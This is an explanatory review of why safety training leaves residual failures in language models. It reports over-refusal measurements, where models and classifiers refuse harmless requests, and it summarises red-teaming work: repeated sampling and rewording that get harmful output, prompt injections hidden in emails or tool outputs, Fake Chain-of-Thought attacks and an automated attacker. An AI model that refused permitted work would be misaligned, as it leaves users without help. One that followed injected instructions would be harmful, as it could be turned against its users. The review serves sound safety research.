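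Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, tested this on a problem small enough to calculate exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier to set the reward. They counted a completion as bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning quickly lowered the total probability of bad completions but then made little further progress. A method that searched for bad completions lowered it much further. The average reward was nearly the same for all methods, so the researchers could not have used it to tell which model was safer.

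A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes the dependence on sampling easy to see. It draws several outputs for a prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The model then becomes more likely to produce outputs with positive advantages and less likely to produce those with negative ones. If the reward is simply 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, a group teaches the model something about safety only if it contains both kinds. For a group of *G* outputs, the chance of this is

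1 − (1 − *p*)ᴳ − *p*ᴳ

With eight outputs, the chance is 99 percent when *p* is 0.5 but only 8 percent when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99. Eight failures give advantages of zero, just as eight safe replies do, so the algorithm learns little from prompts that the model nearly always handles safely or on which it nearly always fails.

This happens often in practice. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In half of the groups of eight outputs, every output was unsafe. On difficult prompts, the failure rate stayed high during training while the unsafe outputs became more varied.

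Chen and colleagues trace the growing variety to two other terms that developers often add to the training objective, a reward for variety and a penalty for departing from the original model. When all the advantages are zero, only these terms remain. If the model can reach only unsafe replies, training can only spread its probability more evenly among them. With equal weight on the two terms, each reply's new probability is proportional to the square root of its old one. Two unsafe replies with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent would move to 75 and 25 percent, and every reply would still be unsafe.

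Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had earlier proved, in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, that for rewards of any kind, a prompt's expected gradient is close to zero whenever its rewards barely vary, even if those rewards are low. Supervised training need not have this problem. In the toy model with *r* = 1, reducing the failure probability from 99.9 to 50 percent takes about 1,000 steps of policy-gradient training but eight of cross-entropy training. Cross-entropy training is faster because it provides a safe reply to copy, whereas policy-gradient training depends on the model happening to produce one.

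Razin and colleagues found many such prompts in three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, and reinforcement learning did little to raise the rewards on them. Raising the learning rate, changing the temperature or adding a bonus for variety did not solve the problem. A short supervised phase before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, supervised training on 1 percent of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96 percent of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. These experiments used small models from 2019, and none of the tasks concerned safety.

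Two recent methods for safety training also begin by supplying safe replies. Chen and colleagues add written safe replies for the model to imitate. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety instruction during training so that hard prompts produce some safe outputs, then removes it for testing. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, ordinary GRPO lowered Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 35 to 28 percent, while Chen and colleagues' full method lowered it to 4 percent. Their method includes several other changes, so the safe replies may not account for the whole difference.

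### Conflict with helpfulness

Some harmful requests are hard because they closely resemble harmless ones. A nurse and someone planning a poisoning might ask about lethal doses of a common medicine in exactly the same words. Suppose that 30 of every 100 such requests are harmful, and the training data pair these with refusals and the other 70 with answers. If the model has only the wording to go on, cross-entropy training will lead it to refuse 30 percent of the time. It will answer 70 percent of the harmful requests, and more training steps won't lower that figure.

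Reinforcement learning would push the model to either always answer or always refuse. If the penalties for wrongly answering and wrongly refusing were equal, the model would get the most reward by always answering. If the penalty for wrongly answering were five times as large, it would do best by always refusing, including all 70 harmless requests. Developers can choose which mistake to accept, but they need more information about the user or the situation to avoid both.

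In other cases, the prompts differ but the model does not separate them well. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) examined models' internal representations, the patterns of numbers that encode a prompt. It found that models could not effectively distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones that they wrongly refuse. Altering these representations balanced safety and over-refusal better than existing methods did, so the problem can be at least partly fixed.

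The results of Chen and colleagues also suggest that much over-refusal is avoidable. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, GRPO cut the HarmBench failure rate from 52 to 19 percent but raised over-refusal from 0.4 to 25.6 percent on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that can look harmful. Their own method reached a HarmBench rate of 21 percent and left over-refusal at 0.4 percent. It used different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, and kept the model close to the original only on the harmless ones. One training method's best trade-off may therefore be far from the best possible.

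### Gaps in the training data

A model may also fail because nothing in its training resembled the request. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that adversarial training focuses on finding the worst small changes to a fixed set of prompts and neglects how much of natural language those prompts cover. As a result, a model can resist an elaborate attack but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or in another language.

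To test the value of coverage, Hu and colleagues used a second model to write new prompts that fitted given harmful replies, then trained Llama 3 8B on different numbers of them. Attacks of the same general kind succeeded on 54 percent of test behaviours after training with one prompt per harmful behaviour, and on 22 percent after training with 16. All the models received the same number of weight updates, so the drop came from more varied prompts rather than longer training. Helpfulness on XSTest was about 0.4 for all the trained models, down from 0.66 for the original model.

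The kind of prompt also mattered. When the model was trained on 16 prompts per behaviour that rarely drew out the harmful reply even from an undefended model, attacks still succeeded 61 percent of the time, more often than when it was trained on one effective prompt.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, found that the models protect some demographic groups less than others, with similar gaps in models from several developers. It suggests that safety datasets focus on the best-known kinds of abuse and contain too few examples of others, such as abusive language aimed at disabled people. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from the models' behaviour.

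Results also vary by type of harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested responses to harmful spoken requests. Compared with its overall rate, Gemini 3 Flash's unsafe response rate was 28 percentage points lower for physical harm and 17 points higher for psychological harm. Muse Spark 1.2 had a much lower overall rate but also did disproportionately badly on psychological harm. Such gaps could come from missing training data, vague policies, or requests that are harder to judge.

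### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

Researchers studied individual hard cases in image classifiers well before studying them in language models. Classifiers are easier to study because each image has one correct label and researchers can train thousands of small models. This evidence comes from a different task, but it distinguishes causes that are hard to tell apart in a language model.

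In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) checked whether a classifier labeled each training image correctly each time it came up. They counted a forgetting event whenever the classifier went from right to wrong on an image. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, 92 percent of images had no forgetting events in any of five runs. On CIFAR-10, a more varied set of small photographs in ten classes, the figure was 31 percent. Mostly the same images were forgotten most often in each run, with an average correlation of 0.89 between runs, so chance explains little of the pattern. These images tended to have unusual features or wrong labels.

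Forgetting in language models is also partly predictable. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) found simple patterns linking the examples a model learns to those it forgets. Using these patterns to choose old examples for retraining reduced forgetting. The study did not cover safety training, where a similar method might show which refusals a model is likely to lose.

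A rare example can matter a great deal because it may be the only one of its kind that a classifier has to learn from. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured memorisation as the increase in a model's chance of labelling an image correctly when that image is in its training set. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they trained 2,000 models on random 70 percent subsets and compared the models trained with a given image to those trained without it. About 32 percent of the images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images.

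Feldman and Zhang also found 1,462 test images, nearly 3 percent of the test set, on which accuracy depended noticeably on particular memorised training images. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had this effect. If safety training works similarly, omitting one unusual example could leave a whole type of request unfixed while barely changing the average. They point out that such an example can look statistically just like a mislabelled one, so cleaning a dataset of oddities could remove it. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) uses the same memorisation scores to rank images by how hard they are to unlearn.

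A category can also be hard without being rare. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of images in each class. Before this training, attacks that made small changes to the pixels fooled the classifier on every image. Afterwards, they succeeded on 56 percent of images overall, but on about 83 percent of cats and only 34 percent of cars. The training also raised the error rate on unaltered images by more than 20 percentage points for cats and about 4 for cars.

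Xu and colleagues reproduced this in a mathematical model with two equally common classes, one more spread out than the other. The boundary that minimised average error under attack increased ordinary errors on the spread-out class and reduced them on the compact one. Because the average was already at its minimum, longer training would not have moved the boundary. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found similar gaps across many datasets and designs, and traced them partly to classes that look alike. Giving the weaker classes more weight reduced overall accuracy or robustness. The audits of language models described above also found uneven protection, but without a balanced training set like that of Xu and colleagues, they could not separate the effects of difficulty and rarity.

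### When longer training helps

Longer training helps when a hard case still consistently pushes training in the right direction, as in the toy model. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a related result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Even after the classifier labels every training example correctly, further training keeps moving its boundary towards the one with the widest margin between the classes. This movement is extremely slow. In the toy model, the gap between the two replies' scores grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps, from 6.9 after 1,000 steps to 9.2 after 10,000.

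Developers can look for this pattern by sampling a known hard prompt many times at several checkpoints. In the toy model, 1/*p* rises in a straight line as training continues. If 1/*p* has stayed flat for a long time, developers probably need different data or a different source of feedback. The check works only while failures on the prompt are frequent enough for sampling to measure *p*.

Further training can also do harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained image classifiers became less robust on new images even as they improved on the training images. On CIFAR-10, the error rate under attack fell to 43.2 percent, then rose to 51.4 percent by the end of training. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.7 to 85.5 percent. Keeping the best checkpoint from basic adversarial training matched TRADES, a newer algorithm widely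 seen as a substantial advance. None of the other remedies they tried, used alone, worked much better than early stopping. This is good evidence for early stopping, though they chose checkpoints by average error, which can hide a class that is getting worse.

Language models are a looser parallel. Latif and colleagues tested OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from successive stages of training, on two sets of harmful requests. In the instruction-following version, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.0 percent after supervised training to 3.9 percent at the end of reinforcement learning on one set, and from 4.8 to 9.8 percent on the other. The last checkpoint was therefore not the safest, but because the later stages used different data and objectives, the increases do not show that extending one stage would have made the model less safe.

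The evidence is more direct for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that, as DPO continues, the probability of the preferred reply can start to fall too. Training keeps pushing down the probability of rejected replies that are already very unlikely, which shifts probability towards the outputs that are already most likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to these downward pushes, which make errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. If the preferred reply is a refusal, the gap between it and the rejected answer could keep widening while the refusal became less likely.

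Adding more safety data can reduce a model's general ability and make it refuse harmless requests. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) applied DPO with up to 100,000 unsafe prompts and found losses in general ability from about 10,000 prompts onwards, though the threshold varied between models. Llama 3.1 70B became both the safest model in the study and the most prone to over-refusal, while Qwen 2.5 72B's refusal rate on the over-refusal test stayed stable even with the largest datasets.

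## Failures that remain after refusal training

A refusal-trained model can decline a harmful request on the first try and still comply within the next few thousand. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by sending five open models the same 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each.

### Ten thousand outputs per request

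The requests for harmful help come from StrongREJECT, a public safety test, and are plainly worded, with no jailbreak. Angell and colleagues first took a single greedy output (temperature 0) for each request, then sampled 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1. A small language model trained as a judge scored each output from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25, on how much it would help someone with harmful aims. Scores of 0.75 or more counted as failures. One output that scored 0.75 began with a legal warning and then gave general steps.

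| Model | Requests that failed with one greedy output | Requests that failed at least once in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B failed on five requests at first and on about 230 after 10,000 attempts. In a smaller run, with 100 outputs for each of 100 requests, it failed at least once on only 11. So on roughly six requests in ten, failures were too rare to show up in 100 attempts but frequent enough to show up in 10,000.

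The number of attempts also affects which model looks safer. With one greedy output per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied. In the run with 100 outputs, Qwen failed on 17 requests and Llama on 11. Beyond about 1,000 outputs, Llama did worse. Qwen seems to have more requests with moderately high failure probabilities, and Llama more with very low ones. If two checkpoints of one model differed in this way, developers would have to decide how many attempts they were worried about before they could say which was safer.

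### Temperature and the number of attempts

The comparison in the table varies both the number of outputs and the temperature, because the 10,000 outputs were sampled at a higher temperature than the single one. In other experiments with the temperature held fixed, more attempts still revealed many more failing prompts.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2-7B at temperature 0.8. They found no failures with one output per request, but with 100 outputs per request, half the requests produced at least one failure according to the strictest of their three automatic judges.

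*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) reports a larger test of two Llama 2 and two Qwen models at temperature 1, with 100 prompts from each of four safety test sets. On average, 45 percent of prompts produced at least one unsafe output in 16 attempts, 70 percent in 64 and about 97 percent in 1,024. Llama-2-7B did best on AdvBench, one of the four sets, but even there the share rose from 9 to 18 to 73 percent over the same numbers of attempts. Hajra and colleagues also used the failures they found as training examples. The attack success rate afterwards was still between 24 and 41 percent, and it was lowest when the training examples were most varied.

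Broadwater and Broadwater saw the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B as in Gemma, on the same 5,694 prompts and at a temperature of 0.2. With 150 outputs per prompt instead of five, the average rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 7.50 to 7.54 percent, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe output about doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

Temperature mostly affects how consistently a model responds to the same harmful prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four open models, five times at each of four temperatures, and labelled every output as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed between runs on 5 to 12 percent of prompts at temperature 0, depending on the model, and on 13 to 24 percent at temperature 1. But full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent of outputs, perhaps because some outputs were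 too incoherent to be useful.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also found that temperature had little effect on the average failure rate. When temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, the failure rates of three models barely changed, while GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, failed less often, with its rate falling from about 8 to 3 percent. The higher temperature in Angell and colleagues' experiment therefore probably mattered mainly because it let repeated attempts produce different outputs.

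Studies report very different failure rates for the same model. Hajra and colleagues found unsafe outputs from Qwen2.5-7B on 87 percent of prompts after 64 attempts, while Angell and colleagues found them on 17 percent after 100 attempts at the same temperature. The two studies used different prompts, but a gap this large suggests that their judges also applied different criteria for unsafe output.

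### How much of this could be judge error

Sampling 10,000 outputs gives a judge 10,000 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one safe output in 10,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a perfectly safe prompt is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This error rate is almost exactly the share of requests on which Qwen2.5-7B appeared to fail. By the rule of three, people would have to check about 30,000 safe outputs without finding a false alarm to rule it out directly.

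If the false-alarm rate *f* is the same for every prompt and every model, Olmo's result limits it indirectly. Even if all of Olmo's apparent failures were false alarms, the chance that a request produces at least one false alarm, 1 − (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, could not exceed 17.9 percent, so *f* could not be much above 2 in 100,000. A request goes unflagged only if it produces neither a real failure nor a false alarm, so this limit also sets a minimum on real failures. For Llama-3.1-8B, 26 percent of requests went unflagged, and at least 82.1 percent would have produced no false alarm. The share with no real failure is then at most 26/82.1, or 32 percent, so at least 68 percent of requests produced a real failure. The same calculation gives at least 56 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, 11 percent for Phi-4 and zero for Olmo itself.

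The assumption that the judge errs equally often on every model is the weak point, because some models write more half-refusals and muddled answers, which are harder to label. Larsen found that a judge gave different labels to identical outputs in 0.44 percent of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61 percent of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B, about eight times the rate. That was a different judge, run with some randomness, so the figures don't transfer directly. But a false-alarm rate only seven times Olmo's limit would account for all of Llama 3.1 8B's 74 percent.

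The smaller run, with 100 outputs per request, gives better evidence and shows that evenly spread false alarms cannot explain the results. If such errors had led the judge to flag 74 percent of Llama's requests after 10,000 outputs, it would have flagged only about 1.3 percent after 100, but it flagged 11 percent. For Qwen, it would have flagged about 1 percent after 100 outputs, but it flagged 17 percent.

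Errors could still cluster on certain prompts if the judge repeatedly misread the same kind of reply, and the human check by Broadwater and Broadwater suggests that this happens. Their judge had flagged 90 of the 200 outputs checked, and the rater disagreed with 17 of those flags. If the same proportion of Gemma's flagged outputs were wrong, and the errors fell evenly across prompts, the judge would have mistakenly flagged more than 900 prompts in the longer run. It flagged only 290 prompts in total. Either Gemma's outputs were easier to judge than the sample suggests, or the mistakes fell repeatedly on the same prompts.

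Together, these calculations make it very unlikely that random judge error produced the whole rise from 1.6 to 74 percent. They don't show how many of the rarest failures, such as those on requests with one or two flagged outputs in 10,000, are real. Someone could find out by reading only the flagged outputs, which for Olmo come from just 56 requests.

### What counts as a failure

Even a judge that followed its instructions perfectly could give a misleading rate if the instructions were too broad. Nguyen and colleagues applied three automatic judges to the 5,000 outputs from their repeated test. A check for common refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as failures, because each had at least one output without such a phrase. A trained classifier counted 80 percent of them, and a language model, which rated how specific and convincing each answer was, counted 50 percent. One of the researchers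 read the outputs and, without using fixed criteria, estimated about 42 percent. Some of the outputs counted as harmful help were incoherent text containing words from the request.

Broadwater found that the definition of failure could also change how models compare. The study generated 100 outputs at temperature 0 for each of 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. When only harmful outputs counted as failures, Gemma 3n E4B failed 5.4 percent of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3 percent, a ratio of about 4. When replies that did not clearly refuse also counted, the rates were 19.5 and 1.7 percent, a ratio of about 11. Adding incoherent outputs left Gemma at 19.5 percent but raised GPT-OSS-20B to 7.8 percent, a ratio of about 2.5. Under the two broader definitions, even a harmless academic reply to a harmful request counted as a failure if it contained no explicit refusal.

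Broadwater contrasts these rates with a shallow test of the same prompts, which used three outputs per prompt, also at temperature 0. Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 on that test, and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. Broadwater presents the contrast as evidence that shallow testing understates risk, but taking more outputs should not change an average, and it did not in the larger study of 5,694 prompts. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since the shallow test gave half marks to replies that did not clearly refuse. Scored that way, the outputs in the longer run would have averaged about 0.88 and 0.92, still well below the shallow scores. The rest of the gap probably comes from some other difference between the two tests, perhaps in the judging. The study's evidence on individual prompts is more convincing, since all four models had fewer prompts with no failures in the longer run.

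Some prompts are hard because the policy is unclear. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 outputs had the same label. Of 112 copyright requests, 89 percent were unstable, compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests the model had no clear guidance on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. In such cases, developers may need to settle the policy before further training can help.

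### Ordinary rewording

So far, the wording of each request has stayed fixed. Angell and colleagues also had another language model, Grok-3, produce 25 ordinary rewrites of each request, none intended to get around refusals. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four of the 313, leaving 309 requests and 7,725 rewrites. The rewrites generally kept the meaning, though some dropped a detail.

Angell and colleagues estimated the failure probability of each rewrite using importance sampling, which needs fewer outputs to measure rare failures. Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's failure probability went from about one in a million in the original wording to 19 percent in the worst rewrite. Llama-3.1-8B's went from about one in ten million to 28 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.02 to 45 percent.

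Even 10,000 outputs are too few to check a probability of one in a million, so the exact size of these jumps depends on the estimation method. The high probabilities are easy to check. Angell and colleagues did so by sampling 100 outputs for each of 100 requests, using both the original wording and the rewrite with the highest estimate.

| Model | Requests that failed in the original wording | Requests that failed in the worst rewrite |
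|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

These are the worst of 25 wordings, so a typical rewrite would produce fewer failures. Judge error spread evenly across outputs explains these results even less well. To flag 61 percent of requests within 100 outputs, a judge would have to wrongly flag about one output in 100, and at that rate it would have flagged nearly every original request well before the 10,000th output.

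For Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, sampling 100 outputs from the worst rewrite of each request revealed failures on about as many requests as sampling 10,000 outputs from the original wording. A very low failure probability on a test prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model handles the underlying request safely. Testers who can sample only a limited number of outputs would probably learn more by dividing them among several wordings than by using just one. Training on a single failing wording may also not fix failures on similar wordings, which is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that adversarial training was more effective with more varied prompts.

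### Larger models and deployed systems

The models in the 10,000-output experiment are small, and none writes out its reasoning before answering. Size alone does not determine the result, since the share of failing requests ranged from 18 to 74 percent among the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Better safety training could explain much of that difference, and frontier developers put far more effort into such training than most publishers of small models.

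Some evidence comes from larger and closed models. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated sampling also made attacks more successful on Llama 3.1 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but belongs to the same 2024 generation. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fully complied with 3.4 and 3.6 percent, respectively, of altered versions of prompts they normally refused. The alterations never changed the outcome for most of the original prompts, so the failures were concentrated on a minority.

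Newer models are not perfectly consistent either. According to *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), Claude models behaved consistently across paraphrases 87 to 89 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 75 percent. A model can also be inconsistent by sometimes refusing a request it should answer, so these figures don't give failure rates.

None of these studies sampled thousands of outputs per request from a current frontier model, and a frontier model's failure rate can't be inferred from the results for small models. The true rate might be too low for an experiment of this size to reveal much. If a model failed one time in a million on every harmful request, 10,000 attempts at each request would reveal a failure on only about 1 percent of requests, but a very busy service could still produce failures every day.

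Deployed systems also have protections that most of these experiments left out. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless. A separate classifier blocked 794 prompts before the model could answer, and the model refused another 790. If the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, resending a blocked prompt won't get it through, but rewording it might. A drawback of the classifier is that 517 of the prompts it blocked were harmless according to their source datasets.

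A short safety instruction can also reduce failures. Broadwater and Broadwater sampled 25 outputs from Qwen 2.5 7B for each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests. Without a safety instruction, the model failed at least once on 57 requests. When instructed to help with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones, it failed at least once on six.

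## Failures that remain after adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers can repeatedly search for failures and retrain the model until the search finds very few. But a search can find nothing because the model is safe or because the attacker is weak, and developers can't tell which from the result alone.

### The loop and where it stops

In each round of adversarial training, an attacker, which may be a person, a program or another language model, tries to make the current model fail. A judge checks which attempts succeeded. The developers add those cases to the training data and retrain the model. The attacker then searches again, because rerunning the old attacks would show only whether the model had learned the old fixes.

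Suppose an attacker relies on a technique that works half the time and has never tried a second one that works 5 percent of the time. Training cuts the first technique's success rate to 0.1 percent and has no effect on the second. A test that used only the first technique would show a 500-fold reduction in the attacker's success rate. An attacker who switched to the second would still succeed 5 percent of the time, only a tenfold reduction from the original 50 percent.

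A developer can call adversarial training finished only with respect to a particular attacker with a particular budget of time or attempts. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) proposed two measures for cases where a single failure would be catastrophic: the failure rate on a fixed set of adversarial examples, and how hard it is to find a new example. The second measure is more informative about an attacker who can change approach.

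### Redwood Research's injury filter

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the idea on a deliberately simple task. A language model read three sentences of a story and added a fourth, which was not supposed to injure any of the characters. A smaller model, the filter, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury and blocked the sentence if the estimate was above a threshold. An injury that got past the filter counted as a failure.

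The researchers trained a baseline filter on about 166,000 labelled story passages, then added adversarial examples in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the filter scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these passages to produce more. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the filter's score. The researchers trained every filter on the same number of passages, so any improvement came from the kind of example rather than the quantity.

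The researchers also set a very strict threshold, looking for the lowest one at which people still rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. They blocked any sentence with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2 percent. This blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the story model could write another each time.

On 100,033 new passages, 2,447 of which contained an injury, the baseline and final filters each missed two injuries. With so few misses, the true miss rate of either filter could plausibly lie between 0.01 and 0.3 percent, so the test could not rule out a large improvement or decline. It does show that ordinary failures were already rare before adversarial training, largely because of the strict threshold.

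Contractors could still find failures quickly. Working by hand, they took an average of 20 minutes to beat the baseline filter and 44 minutes to beat the final one. At that rate, a contractor would find about 11 failures in the final filter in an eight-hour day. With the tool, the averages fell to 13 minutes for the baseline filter and 26 for the final one.

Random testing would rarely have exposed the baseline filter's failures, because only about one in 36,000 of the passages the filter accepted contained an injury. Someone reading accepted passages at random, at ten seconds each, would need about 100 hours to find one. The contractors had an advantage over this reader because they could write the final sentence themselves, even one that the story model might never have produced.

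Ziegler and colleagues also examined whether adversarial training had created new weaknesses. They collected the passages that beat each filter and tested every filter on each collection. The final filter resisted attacks aimed at earlier filters, but the passages that beat it worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. If the last round of training had introduced these failures, the earlier filters should have caught many of the passages. Most of the remaining failures therefore probably existed before that round, and training had not removed them.

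Some of this overlap may come from ambiguous passages that would be hard for any filter to classify. The researchers asked contractors to push the filter's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, and many contractors did this by only hinting at the injury. A researcher rated ten passages per filter, without knowing which filter each had fooled, and found the later filters' failures somewhat less severe. This could mean that the worst failures were gone, or that contractors weren't looking for them.

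Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published later in 2022, supports the second explanation. One researcher spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a passage that unmistakably described a violent death, and the final filter gave it a 0.10 percent chance of containing an injury. Redwood concluded that it had fallen well short of its goal of building a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and that its original announcement had been too positive.

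The final filter had not learned the adversarial examples very well either. At an ordinary threshold of 50 percent, it labelled more than 99 percent of the tool-assisted test passages as safe, although most contained an injury. Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter becoming more likely to flag passages that looked like attacks, without getting better at recognising injuries in general.

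Infrequent retraining may have contributed to the remaining failures. The researchers updated the filter only once while contractors were using the final tool, and many contractors kept repeating simple tactics that worked. More frequent updates could have made those tactics ineffective and pushed contractors to search more widely. Redwood Research therefore did not treat the project as evidence that adversarial training cannot work. The filter was also small, even for 2022, and often failed because of poor reading comprehension. Its failure rates can't be applied to current models, but the difference between random testing and a determined search doesn't depend on the model being small.

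### GPT-Red

Automated attackers can search much faster than contractors. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find and patch weaknesses in the company's browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a stronger attacker, trained with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs.

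GPT-Red, the attacker, learns through self-play against several defender models that train at the same time. In each scenario, it controls one thing, such as the body of an email or the output of a tool. It earns a reward if it causes a genuine failure, for example by getting the defender to follow instructions hidden in the email. The defender must both resist the attack and complete its original task to earn a reward, because otherwise it could earn the reward by refusing to read email at all.

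As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones. This addresses the problem Redwood Research had with contractors repeating the same tactics. After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI found that this made the model more robust without reducing its general abilities or making it refuse more legitimate requests.

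GPT-Red also showed how much a safety measurement depends on the attacker. In a set of scenarios outside GPT-Red's training, human attackers broke GPT-5.1 in 13 percent of cases, while GPT-Red broke it in 84 percent. Developers who relied on the human attackers would have missed most of the scenarios in which the model could fail.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override instructions from the developer or OpenAI. This rate is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts. The test scenarios were kept out of training, but GPT-Red had also supplied the model's training data.

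"Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, a class of direct injection, succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports only that the rate is below 10 percent. If it were 5 percent, and the 0.05 percent average included these attacks, they could make up at most 1 percent of the attempts, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.05 percent.

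The two figures may well come from different test sets. An early version of GPT-Red discovered the Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks, whereas the 0.05 percent figure is for the finished GPT-Red, which may rarely use them. The average success rate across an attacker's attempts can be very low even if one known technique works 100 times as often. A reader would need the success rate and number of attempts for each class of attack to rule this out.

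OpenAI kept searching for jailbreaks after these rates became low. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. It planned to continue automated attacks for as long as the model was in use. When someone reports a new jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, applies a fix and tests again. Some fixes change the classifiers around the model rather than the model itself, so the original weakness can remain.

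### How OpenAI counts attacks on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued this kind of training with GPT-6 Astra and tested the model's resistance in several ways. The table gives three of the results as failure rates. The earlier model in the second and third rows is GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | What the rate counts | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal indirect injections | Failures per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
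| Gray Swan's indirect injections | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Cyber jailbreaks | Requests not refused | 41% | 8.5% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's internal test of indirect prompt injection, where malicious instructions arrive in third-party content such as a webpage. The average share of queries on which the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. The second row comes from an outside company that tests AI systems, Gray Swan, which used 1,810 curated attacks from its prompt-injection arena, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The third row comes from OpenAI's separate set of cyber jailbreaks. GPT-6 Astra has the same rate there as on Gray Swan's test by coincidence.

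The 0.21% figure is a share of queries, while the 8.5% figure is the chance of at least one success in a series of 15 attempts. A series with one success therefore counts the same as a series with fifteen. Because the two figures measure different things, the difference of about 8.3 percentage points is not a meaningful measure of the risk that outside attackers add.

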